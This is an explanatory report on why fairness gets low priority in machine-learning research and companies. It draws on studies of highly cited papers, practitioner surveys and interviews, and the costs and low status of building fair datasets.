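# Why fairness gets low priority in machine-learning research, and who ends up raising it

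## What fairness work consists of and what giving it priority means

Fairness in machine learning is the aim that a system or dataset not systematically serve some groups of people worse than others, though researchers dispute the exact definition. It matters when systems help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and also when they only describe people, as search engines and image captioners do. Fairness work means defining, measuring and repairing differences in how well groups are served. It includes collecting representative data and paying data labelers properly. Researchers who study universities and companies have found that this work usually gets lower priority than performance, novelty and speed, and that it falls to a small number of people who care about it.

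A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers gather training data, such as past borrowers' records and whether each one repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. The developers then run the model on a test set, made up of examples held back from training, and summarise the results in one figure, such as accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. For a product, the figure may be revenue or monthly users. Colleagues and managers use this figure, called the headline metric, to judge the model and often the team behind it.

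### A gap that the average hides

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 qualified applicants, meaning people who would repay. Group A has 800 of them and group B has 200. The model accepts 90% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B.

| | Qualified applicants | Correctly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Group B | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
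| Everyone | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

The overall rate of 86% hides the 20-point gap between the groups, which appears only when somebody calculates the rate for each group separately. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but more than two fifths of those wrongly rejected.

By the same arithmetic, a team that follows the headline metric has little reason to start with group B. Raising group B from 70% to 90% would add 40 correct acceptances and bring the overall rate to 90%. Raising group A from 90% to 95% would have the same effect on both figures, but would widen the gap between the groups to 25 points.

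*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) lists several causes of such gaps: prejudice among the people who label training data, too few examples from marginalised groups, and the subjective choices data scientists make when they specify the problem and prepare the data. One branch of fairness research deals with allocation, which includes loans, hiring and pretrial detention. A second deals with representation, which covers stereotypes, slurs and poor understanding of some dialects. In this second branch there may be no acceptance rate to compare, and much of the research goes into defining the problem.

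### What it takes to find the gap and close it

The lender first has to decide which groups to compare and then find out who belongs to each, and neither is easy. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 others. One technical director told them that the relevant groups depend on the application. For software that grades writing, they might be native and non-native speakers. Teams often have no data on who belongs to which group. School policies and US privacy law typically bar companies that serve schools from collecting pupils' individual demographic data. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it.

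The next step is to choose a fairness metric, a number that compares the model's results across groups. The table compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people whom the model accepts. A model with equal rates satisfies the criterion called equal opportunity. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) describe two common alternatives in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Statistical parity requires similar outcomes across groups. Equalized odds requires similar true positive rates and similar false positive rates, the share of unqualified people whom the model accepts. Someone has to choose among these criteria because a model often cannot satisfy several at once.

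The test set must also include enough people from the smaller group. With 200 qualified applicants from group B, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With 20 applicants, the margin would be about 20 points, as wide as the gap, and a sceptical colleague could attribute the difference to chance.

Teams usually start fixing a fairness problem with the data. Holstein and colleagues found that 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix one had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Teams mostly guessed how much they needed, and one developer complained of waiting two weeks to learn whether a new batch had been enough. The team then retrains the model and tests it again, since a change that helps one group can make the product worse for other users in ways the metrics miss. Sometimes changing the product takes less work. When an image captioner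 kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

All of this happens as a release date approaches, so the last requirement is someone with the authority to delay the release until the repair is done.

Where the repair runs through data, a head count of groups covers only part of what people mean by a fair dataset. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, drew three dimensions from interviews with people who had built such datasets:

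- **Composition** is the diversity of what the dataset contains: here, whether group B appears often enough and in enough variety.
- **Process** covers equitable pay for the people who supply and label the data, and recognition for those who curate it.
- **Release** asks whether the finished dataset is transparent and openly accessible.

A dataset can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A perfectly balanced collection of faces may have been labelled by underpaid annotators, and a bank's carefully assembled loan records may be impossible to publish. Each dimension adds its own costs, so a team that budgets only for composition will underestimate the total.

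### Four signs of priority

How highly people rank fairness becomes clear when it competes with another goal for the same week or the same budget. Asking them whether they value fairness reveals little about that ranking. Four things are easier to observe.

The first is time, meaning whether the schedule sets aside days to evaluate each group separately and act on the results. Money covers staff, data, annotators and computing. Authority is the power to require that a model be retrained or to hold back a launch, rather than just recommend it. Credit is whatever advances a career where the person works, such as authorship, a good performance review or promotion.

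*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems in companies, and all four signs appear in it. Practitioners said they had to fit their evaluations into timelines and budgets set by product teams, and they described understaffed teams and review boards without clear authority. A few companies did give some credit, by making good documentation of model evaluations part of employees' performance targets.

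Signs of how much priority a company gives fairness may conflict. A company can spend money on a fairness team but give it no say over launches. An outside observer who looks only at headcount would overestimate the priority.

Stated priority is what people and organisations say matters to them, in published principles, survey answers or the opening paragraphs of papers. Enacted priority is how they distribute time, money, authority and credit. The two often differ. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 software practitioners who recognised fairness as a concern but often put model performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of it. Deng and colleagues found studies of organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. These organisations were in finance, human resources and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy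 laws already apply. A persistent gap between policy, daily practice and results is called decoupling.

A team may do no fairness work for reasons other than low priority. It may never have heard of the problem, may lack the statistical training to measure it, or may have no lawful way to collect group labels. Deng and colleagues separate awareness (knowing that the issue exists and matters) from knowledge (having the skills to deal with it) and attitude (how much people value it against competing aims such as speed to market). Low priority shows most clearly when a team knew about a gap, could have worked on it, and spent the time on something else.

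### Where the work happens

Three settings recur in the research. University groups consist mostly of professors and doctoral students, who depend on grants and publish papers. Company research labs also publish papers, but an employer pays for the work and may have a view on what they publish. Product teams, which include engineers, designers and product managers, build the systems that customers use and are responsible for launches and revenue. People earn credit differently in each setting, so a paper at a leading conference can make a doctoral student's career but do very little for a product manager.

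Fairness also has a specialist community, which is young. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, she knew of nobody else studying them. She wrote the post just after sitting on the closing panel of a one-day workshop in Montréal on 12 December 2014. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas had organised the workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), they cited a White House report's warning that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and asked the field how to reach high accuracy while eliminating discriminatory bias.

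The workshop became a series called FAT/ML, whose fifth meeting, FAT/ML (2018), was in Stockholm. A larger offshoot, the FAT* conference, had first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers on the programme. Benthall explained in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that the asterisk was a wildcard, showing that the conference ranged more widely than the workshops it succeeded. According to its own historical note, the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and changed its name after the 2020 meeting. It is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

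The FAccT conference has grown quickly since. FAccT (2025) reports 812 submissions, up from 725 the year before. FAccT (2026) reports 985 submissions, of which 325 were accepted. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, dealt with evaluation, while 30 dealt with law and policy. These figures show that a specialist field exists and attracts researchers. They are weak evidence about priorities in machine learning at large, since a researcher can publish at FAccT while colleagues carry on as before.

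### What the evidence can and cannot show

Evidence about priority comes mainly from papers, surveys and interviews. Each gives a partial view.

In a content analysis, researchers agree on a list of short labels, called codes, then read a set of papers, mark which codes apply and count them. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) combined this coding with a statistical method that groups papers by the words that occur together, using the 224 papers in the conference's 2018–2021 proceedings. Content analysis is good at establishing what authors thought worth telling their reviewers, and anyone can check the count against the texts. But if a paper doesn't mention group differences, its authors may never have looked for them, or they may have looked and cut the paragraph for space. The count also excludes rejected papers.

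Surveys can measure how common opinions and practices are if the people who answer resemble those who do not, which is often doubtful. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people connected with FAccT and received 60 replies. Holstein and colleagues spread their questionnaire through contacts and social media, so nobody knows what population their 267 respondents represent. The percentages also need careful reading, because many questions went only to some respondents. The 73% who had collected more training data are 73% of the 21% whose teams had tried to fix a problem, or about 40 people. Surveys also tend to measure stated priority, since respondents can tick "important" without having acted on it.

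Interviews are the better source for learning how a decision came about, who objected and what happened next, but they cannot establish how common the story is. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad press over fairness, and they warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Other contacts declined to talk because they feared leaks and damage to reputations. Such a sample is likely to reveal the obstacles that committed people meet and to understate indifference.

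Most of what researchers know about fairness work at companies comes from interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Three included contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. Claims that a particular rule or incentive causes teams to do more fairness work therefore have weaker support than descriptions of what practitioners experience. Only nine of the studies had participants from Asia. Researchers in many of the studies asked about responsible AI, a term companies use to cover fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability, so the answers may not hold for fairness alone. The review covers work up to August 2025, most of it on predictive systems such as the lender's model, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings apply to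 companies that build generative AI.

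## How low the priority is: evidence from papers, surveys and interviews

Researchers hardly ever write in a paper that fairness matters less to them than accuracy, so readers have to infer their priorities from what they choose to mention. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues did this for 100 papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They took the most highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019, and added papers from 2008 and 2009 to avoid mistaking a short-lived trend for a lasting preference.

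### What authors of highly cited papers emphasise

A team of six read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of these papers sentence by sentence, looking for values, meaning properties that an author treats as desirable in research. For example, a sentence saying that a method trains faster than its predecessors counts towards efficiency. The team started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they could say with confidence if these were missing from the papers. They coded ten randomly chosen papers together, adding a label whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list, then worked through the full set the same way.

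Birhane and colleagues marked more than 3,500 sentences in the 100 papers and identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalization (how well a method works beyond the cases it was built on) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Fairness was not among these leading values. Values from ethical principles and user rights appeared "very rarely if at all", and no paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

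The team also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society, and how far it discussed possible harm.

| Depth of treatment | Link to a societal need | Negative potential |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| Mention only | 17% | 1% |
| Some justification or discussion | 11% | 1% |
| Rigorous justification, or a discussion that deepens understanding | 4% | 0% |

Only 15% of the papers (the last two rows of the table's middle column) gave any reasons for linking their project to a societal need. Authors usually justified their projects by the needs of other machine-learning researchers. One paper discussed potential negative impacts, and one more mentioned them. Working worse for some groups is a negative impact, so at most two of the 100 papers could have raised it as a risk of their own work. Some of the papers could still have been entirely about fairness, since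 authors can pursue that aim without discussing what might go wrong with their own method.

Two annotators coded each of 40 papers and agreed on the values 87% of the time. But a single sentence expresses only a few of the values on a long list, so two people will often agree just because both left the same values unmarked. Kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Birhane and colleagues call this moderate. Agreement was better on the two sets of grades in the table (0.60 and 0.79) and on how the values ranked. Other annotators might therefore get a different percentage for efficiency or novelty, but they would be unlikely to move ethical principles from the bottom of the list to the top.

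The choice of highly cited papers affects the result more. Birhane and colleagues defend it by arguing that researchers write submissions to persuade reviewers from their own community, and that citations show which papers the community then took up. By that reasoning, the sample shows what the field rewards better than a random sample would, though it is less representative of the average paper. Papers tend to be cited most when many other researchers can reuse them, which favours general-purpose methods over, say, a study of gaps between groups in one medical dataset. A paper that proves a faster bound for an optimisation algorithm may have no groups to compare. Some of the sample also dates from 2008 and 2009, years before the first workshop on fairness at NeurIPS. A random sample from 2019 would probably contain more fairness work, but it would need to contain a great deal more to change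 the ranking.

The study also found that the share of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Birhane and colleagues argue, mainly from passages they quote, that researchers define values such as efficiency in ways that benefit already powerful institutions. This argument is an interpretation, and the counts don't depend on it.

### Newer counts of papers and benchmarks

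All these papers are at least seven years old. The closest thing to an update is the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), though its methods are much coarser.

Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) found that the number of conference papers with ethics-related keywords in their titles had grown since 2015, but the average at major conferences was still low. Title searches take little effort and cover thousands of papers, but they miss papers that deal with fairness in the text and are named after their algorithm. Birhane and colleagues compared automatic labelling with their own reading and found that keyword searches and simple classifiers were biased towards the values that were easiest to spot.

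A later edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading AI conferences in 2024, up 28.8% from 992 in 2023, and described a steady rise since 2019. More of this work is being published, but that doesn't mean the field gives it higher priority. If the conferences accepted 28.8% more papers overall, responsible AI's share stayed the same. The count also includes topics other than fairness, so growth in safety or privacy papers could account for the whole increase.

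According to the most recent edition of Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. HAI could, however, compare which results developers publish on benchmarks, the shared tests they use to show how good a model is. It checked whether the developers of seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, had published results on nine benchmarks of capability and nine of responsible AI. They had published 36 of the 63 possible results for capability and 5 of the 63 for responsible AI. The responsible AI benchmarks include BBQ, a test of fairness and bias from 2021, alongside tests of security and factual accuracy.

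The empty cells reflect only public reporting. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run internal evaluations but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Fairness is also hard to reduce to one universal score, because a metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic system. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which choose their own tests, also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

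None of these counts gives the share of accepted papers that are about fairness, so they cannot establish whether fairness has become more prominent in research since 2019.

### What researchers hear from companies

The broadest evidence on companies comes from a review by Deng and colleagues. They included only peer-reviewed studies that had gathered evidence from people in industry, which excluded papers that only presented a new tool. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two team members annotated the papers, and the whole team sorted the annotations into themes. Most of the 161 studies are recent, with two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

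Researchers mention in more than 120 of the studies, about three quarters, that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. These studies range from Holstein and colleagues' 2019 interviews to papers from 2025. Few findings in this field have been repeated so often with different samples.

The figure is still a count of papers, and a paper can mention the problem because one interviewee complained or because all of them did. Three quarters of the studies also doesn't mean three quarters of companies, since several research teams may have spoken to employees of the same large firms. Researchers who set out to study obstacles are also likely to hear about them. The reviewers know this literature first-hand, since all nine have published studies that met their own criteria, and five of them work at Microsoft Research.

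The count also covers responsible AI as a whole, and it does not separate unwillingness from inability. In more than 120 studies, researchers found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do the work well, even when it was their job. Since there were only 161 studies in total, at least 81 must report both problems. The two problems may reinforce each other, since a company that gives the work low priority has little reason to pay for training.

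### Twenty-six practitioners describe their own projects

In December 2025, Boufaied and colleagues published a much smaller interview study, but one that deals only with fairness. They asked 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries, how they promoted fairness, how they checked for it, and what happened when it competed with something else. They sorted the answers into categories.

| What Boufaied and colleagues asked about | Answers from the 26 participants |
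|---|---|
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | 16 left fairness out of the decision; 6 treated it as negotiable; 4 treated it as a core value |
| Fairness against product features | 16 put features first; 5 put fairness first or level; 3 neglected fairness entirely; 2 decided case by case |
| Checking for fairness | 12 did little or no evaluation; 11 relied on ordinary performance metrics; 3 used fairness metrics |
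| Techniques for promoting fairness | 11 had none; 7 worked on the data; 2 worked on the model |

The four who treated fairness as a core value were willing to spend extra time on it. One, an AI consultant, said she would extend a deadline if she could not guarantee fairness in the data. One of the six who treated it as negotiable described delivering on schedule and telling the supervisor or customer which fairness issues remained. An AI researcher who put deadlines and features first called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

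In their answers about checking for fairness, eleven people inferred it from figures such as accuracy. One of them said a model for a covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

The lender's model from the earlier example would pass that test despite its 20-point gap. A team that checks this way can believe it has looked for unfairness even though it has not compared any groups.

Fairness can get low priority even when practitioners know how to measure it. A data science manager with nine years' experience was one of the three who used proper fairness metrics. He named statistical parity, equalized odds and several others, and used Microsoft's Fairlearn software to plot fairness against accuracy. He also documented results by gender, age and region. Yet he said that fairness got lower priority than other features unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement.

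The sample of 26 people covered 23 countries, so it supports almost no conclusions about any one country. Participants had about four and a half years' experience on average, and most worked in teams of four to twelve, so the findings may not apply to large companies with specialist fairness staff. Several worked on wireless communication, remote sensing or smart cities, where it is often unclear which groups of people a model could treat unfairly. One said her fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic equally well across all types of road. People in such fields may report no fairness techniques because the question rarely arises in their work.

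Boufaied and colleagues (December 2025) recruited people with practical AI experience, whether or not they had ever dealt with fairness. For *Navigating Fairness* (2024), Pant, Hoda and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and accepted only those who had met fairness-related cases at work. That is a sensible way to learn how people handle such cases, but it leaves out everyone who never noticed one. Only three suitable people volunteered in the first round, and another 19 came forward after the researchers offered a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars. Boufaied and colleagues' broader recruitment is better for judging how ordinary practitioners treat fairness.

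### Evidence that practitioners care, and care more than before

Other studies give a more favourable picture. The most direct challenge is *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), in which Jakesch and colleagues asked AI practitioners, a representative sample of the US population and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) about competing values. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the crowdworkers leaned towards safety and privacy. This result would be hard to explain if practitioners were simply indifferent to fairness.

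Like other surveys, though, this one measures the priority people say they give to fairness. Respondents can choose fairness over performance in a questionnaire without delaying a launch or costing anyone a bonus.

Concern also seems to have grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before a researcher asked about them, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because European and Californian law had already forced companies to think about it. In more recent studies, even people whose jobs don't formally include responsible AI can explain why it matters.

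In a 2024 survey, Marie Oldfield compared her respondents' answers with those that Holstein and colleagues had collected in 2019, and found that a larger share now considered fairness an important concern. She read this as a general move towards giving fairness priority, but acknowledged that the samples and study designs differed. Some of the increase may therefore come from differences in who answered.

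Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and all of them again in 2023. Whatever their experience with responsible AI, they described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. A change of sample cannot account for this result, since she interviewed the same people both times. But ethics is a wider subject than fairness, and the practitioners' impressions of changing attitudes don't show whether anyone's schedule or budget changed.

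The rise has been uneven. European practitioners tend to be more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often attribute this to the EU's data protection law. Several of the few studies of practitioners in Asia found technical staff who were enthusiastic about progress and played down the importance of responsible AI. A 2023 comparison by Di Di found that US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while their Chinese counterparts hoped it would reduce income differences between regions. That hope is also a kind of concern for fairness, but a questionnaire built around US categories could easily record it as a lack of awareness.

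Fairness ranks differently across surveys that ask practitioners to rank the values within responsible AI. Deng and colleagues found four such surveys, all of which ranked privacy first. Jakesch and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues in 2023, found fairness among the higher priorities. Pant and colleagues in 2024 and Olson and colleagues in 2025 found it below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to context and sampling. The two lower rankings are also the two later ones, but four surveys with different questions and respondents cannot establish a decline.

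These rankings also compare fairness only with other ethical values, not with goals such as speed. A practitioner who ranks fairness fifth may still care about it more than about speed, and one who ranks it first may drop the whole list when a deadline approaches. Fairness's rank matters when a company has to divide a fixed responsible-AI budget, but it reveals little about the size of that budget.

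### What the gap between stated and enacted priority explains

The surveys and the interviews mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jakesch and colleagues asked people which values they would put first, while Boufaied and colleagues asked what had happened in projects where fairness competed with performance, deadlines and features. The same person could truthfully favour fairness in the survey and report in the interview that the team had left it out. This is an inference, since different people took part in the two studies, but it fits the account of the data science manager who measured fairness carefully and still saw other features put ahead of it.

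The same distinction explains how concern can rise while the complaints continue. Researchers were still publishing reports of low priority in 2024 and 2025, even though awareness had grown. If practitioners neglected fairness mainly because they had never heard of it, such reports should have become rarer. Their share could have fallen somewhat without showing in the total, because Deng and colleagues do not break the count down by year. But the fact that the reports continue suggests that telling people about fairness solves only part of the problem.

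Company policies show a similar pattern. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. On a four-level maturity scale, however, the average rose only from 2.0 to 2.3. A company at level 2 is still integrating its practices, and it doesn't have all the necessary ones in place until level 3. The obstacles respondents named included gaps in knowledge (59%) and budget constraints (48%). The survey left out China and covers responsible AI in general rather than fairness specifically. Still, a company can adopt a policy much faster than it can hire people and change how it builds products, so counting policies will make progress look faster than it is.

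*Doing Versus Saying*, Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found a similar gap between policy and practice. The executives broadly agreed that companies had policies on responsible AI, but their organisations struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

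People who say fairness matters may be sincere even when it gets low priority in practice. Much of the evidence of concern comes from individuals, while the evidence of low priority is largely about organisations. An engineer may care a great deal about fairness but have no say over the deadline, and a doctoral student may care just as much but still need a paper that NeurIPS reviewers will accept.

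## Why academic research rewards other work

That doctoral student has to choose a question, find data, show that the results hold up, persuade reviewers and then use the paper to find a job. For a student who wants to build a fairer dataset, there is an easier alternative at almost every step. The fullest account of these steps comes from Zhao and colleagues, who divided dataset fairness into composition, process and release. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they interviewed 30 people who had built fairer datasets.

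### Thirty people who had built fair datasets

The researchers contacted 204 people, first creators of public datasets, then people found through social media, mailing lists and referrals. Ninety-five never replied, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify because the study required participants to have curated at least one dataset they considered fair. Of the 30 who took part, 23 worked at universities and 19 were in North America. Thirteen were graduate students and six were postdoctoral researchers, so most were at a stage where the next job depends heavily on publications.

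In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the curators described how they had defined fairness, what had got in their way and what they had given up. The researchers began their analysis with a list of themes from earlier literature and added to it as they read the transcripts. Starting from that list made them more likely to recognise obstacles that others had already described. They rarely report how many interviewees mentioned a given obstacle. Sony funded the study and several of the researchers worked at Sony AI, but only team members at Arizona State University recruited and interviewed the curators, and they removed names before sharing the transcripts.

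Some obstacles arose at only one stage of building a dataset, such as labelling. Zhao and colleagues sorted the obstacles that arose throughout the process into five levels.

| Level | Obstacles the curators described |
|---|---|
| Individual | Curators' own backgrounds shape what they notice and which categories they use |
| Discipline | Datasets earn little recognition; incentives favour models; few people know the available guidance; responsibility falls on those who already care |
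| Organisation | Money and staff are short; some institutions promote fairness mainly as marketing |
| Regulation | Laws differ between countries, and curators fear breaking rules they do not fully understand |
| Society and politics | People disagree about what is fair and change their minds; wealthy institutions have the most say |

Problems at one level often worsen problems at another. One curator worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release. Another consulted an intellectual property lawyer to find out what data the team could store, but getting that advice would be hard for a student without a budget.

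### Choosing a question the group can finish

A research group can take on a question only if it has the money, people and contacts to answer it. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) examines how this limits research on fairness. It draws on interviews conducted in 2022 with ten senior computer scientists in six European countries, most of whom belonged to an EU-funded project on fair AI.

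The idea of a "doable" problem comes from Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer researchers. A problem is doable when the experiment suits the laboratory running it and when funders, partners and fellow researchers will accept the result. Articulation work is the planning, coordinating and persuading needed to meet these conditions. For example, a student might want to test with real users whether a program explains a model's decisions clearly. The student would have to learn how to design a user study, recruit participants, get some of the supervisor's time and choose an explanation technique that other computer scientists recognise. The articulation work grows if the supervisor is busy or participants drop out, and the project can fail even after a successful experiment if the field does not accept the method.

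Fairness was once hard to turn into a workable research problem. The interviewees recalled that before about 2015, computer scientists cared mainly about problems such as scalability and efficiency. One interviewee searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair. A professor in the Netherlands spent the first few years trying to convince other researchers that the subject mattered.

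Early fairness researchers persuaded their colleagues by presenting results in a familiar form. They trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on a biased dataset and showed which subgroups fared worse. Researchers then defined fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias, and packaged them into software toolkits. Anyone could now calculate the gap between groups on a standard dataset and try to shrink it, much as they would try to raise accuracy. Laboratories could study fairness with the staff, skills and computers they already had.

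The strategy worked. One interviewee's first fairness paper has more than 1,000 citations, and an early paper by another has more than 4,000. NeurIPS and ICML now publish computational research on fairness, so academic research does give some reward for this work. But being early inflates citation totals, because later authors in a growing field keep citing its first papers. Fahimi and colleagues also chose interviewees who were active in the field, so they did not hear from anyone who had tried to publish on fairness and given up.

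Academic research mainly rewards papers that present an algorithm for narrowing the gap between groups on a well-known dataset, which requires no contact with anyone the model might treat unfairly. Studying how rejected applicants experience a lender's model requires recruitment, interviews and probably a social scientist. One German professor wanted the field to rethink basic questions, such as why its datasets record only two genders, but did not expect that to happen if researchers saw fairness as "another machine learning problem". A professor in Belgium disagreed, and thought computer scientists should concentrate on distortions in the data and leave political questions to others. On that view, the narrow focus would be a sensible division of labour.

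Funding also favours narrower work. Projects typically last three to five years, and the professors spent much of their time trying to win new ones, partly to keep their staff employed. One called projects "just a funding tool". A new project has to provide work for the people already in the laboratory, which leaves little room to hire someone with a different background. Researchers often scaled back or dropped user studies when time ran short. A researcher in Greece said projects typically end before a real user tries the software.

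Some interviewees improvised their methods. One professor sent doctoral students to partner organisations for a few days to do ethnography, though they had no formal training and ethnography normally requires a long time among the people under study. Another researcher wanted to know how users perceived an algorithmic system but asked his colleagues instead. Colleagues are a poor substitute in fairness research because people in a computer science laboratory are unlikely to resemble the people a system serves worst.

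Groups are also in a hurry, because they usually need a first paper before they can get the grant. Interviewees complained that more fairness papers were appearing than anyone could read. The Dutch professor said that when a topic becomes fashionable, many people take it up to publish rather than to do something useful. A student in one of these groups can write about fairness, but has good reason to pick a question that existing data can answer.

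### Paying for data that does not exist yet

Researchers often cannot answer the question with existing data, because nobody has collected enough from the groups concerned. The cheap way to get more is to scrape the web, using a program to download text or images in bulk. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that scraping might be the most efficient way to build even a fair dataset, but that getting diverse data ethically was "really hard and really expensive".

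A scraper can only collect what people have uploaded. One curator found plenty of images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from African and Middle Eastern countries. Another noted that most pictures of stoves online are product photographs of clean, new stoves. To photograph stoves in use in under-represented regions, a team has to find people who live there, perhaps give them smartphones, and pay local staff to coordinate the work. A third curator spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow scraping and offered no automated access.

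Labeling the data adds to the cost. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still had difficulty recruiting them. If three experts each spent two minutes on each of 5,000 scans, the labeling would take 500 hours and cost $37,500 at the lower rate, before anyone had trained a model. A colleague who downloads a public dataset can start the same day for free.

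Fair pay for data labellers depends largely on the individual researcher. One curator said that many platforms do nothing to ensure it, so a researcher can stretch a grant by paying less. Researchers who hire a vendor may not be able to check what the labellers are paid. One such researcher believed that the vendor had adjusted pay fairly across countries, but the exact figures were confidential.

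One curator also doubted that people would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large, but larger datasets are harder to check. That curator and one other turned to smaller datasets meant for evaluation. This is a reasonable compromise, but a test can only show that a model works badly for some group. Developers who want to fix the model may still need training data, which is more expensive to produce.

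AI models can now generate examples and labels, which lowers the cost. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a position paper on data quality, explores such methods. Curators in the interviews were sceptical of synthetic data. One said it might fill in missing examples but would still come from the same underlying distribution. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, cites research finding that models that evaluate data have biases of their own, and that models get worse when developers train them on their own output.

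### The low status of data work

The expense matters more because, according to the curators, a finished dataset brings less credit than a new model. One called data "kind of a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research, and another said datasets are generally not valued as contributions.

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews, held between May and July 2020, with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who were applying AI to problems such as cancer detection, credit and crop disease. New models led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs and research residencies. Improving data brought little recognition, partly because the improvement is hard to track. Everyone can see a model's accuracy rise from 90% to 92%, but the benefit of a month spent correcting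 mislabelled records may appear only later, as higher accuracy in a colleague's model.

University courses did little to prepare people for this work. They relied on small, clean datasets, and a faculty member in the United States said that computer scientists never learn to think about data collection. Yet 74% of the practitioners had needed to collect data from scratch.

The consequences were often serious. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a data problem that causes further trouble later. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

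Sambasivan and colleagues studied data quality in general, and only nine of their interviewees worked in academia. But Holstein and colleagues found that collecting more data is the most common way to fix a gap between groups, so the low status of data work is particularly bad for fairness. Zhao and colleagues also cite *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), a study of computer-vision datasets by Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton, as evidence that the field values model work more than data work.

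Publishing datasets has since become more common. NeurIPS has had a separate track for dataset and benchmark papers since 2021. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that submissions of such papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026. Total submissions grew by about 160%, so their share roughly doubled. However, these figures include all benchmarks, such as those for mathematics or coding, so they don't show whether fair datasets, such as carefully balanced sets of medical images, have become more common.

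### Showing that the data is good

Reviewers reasonably want evidence that a dataset's labels are reliable. Authors usually report annotator agreement, which is how often the labels match when several people label the same item. This measure works well when a question has one right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but badly when people have good reasons to differ, such as over whether a comment is offensive.

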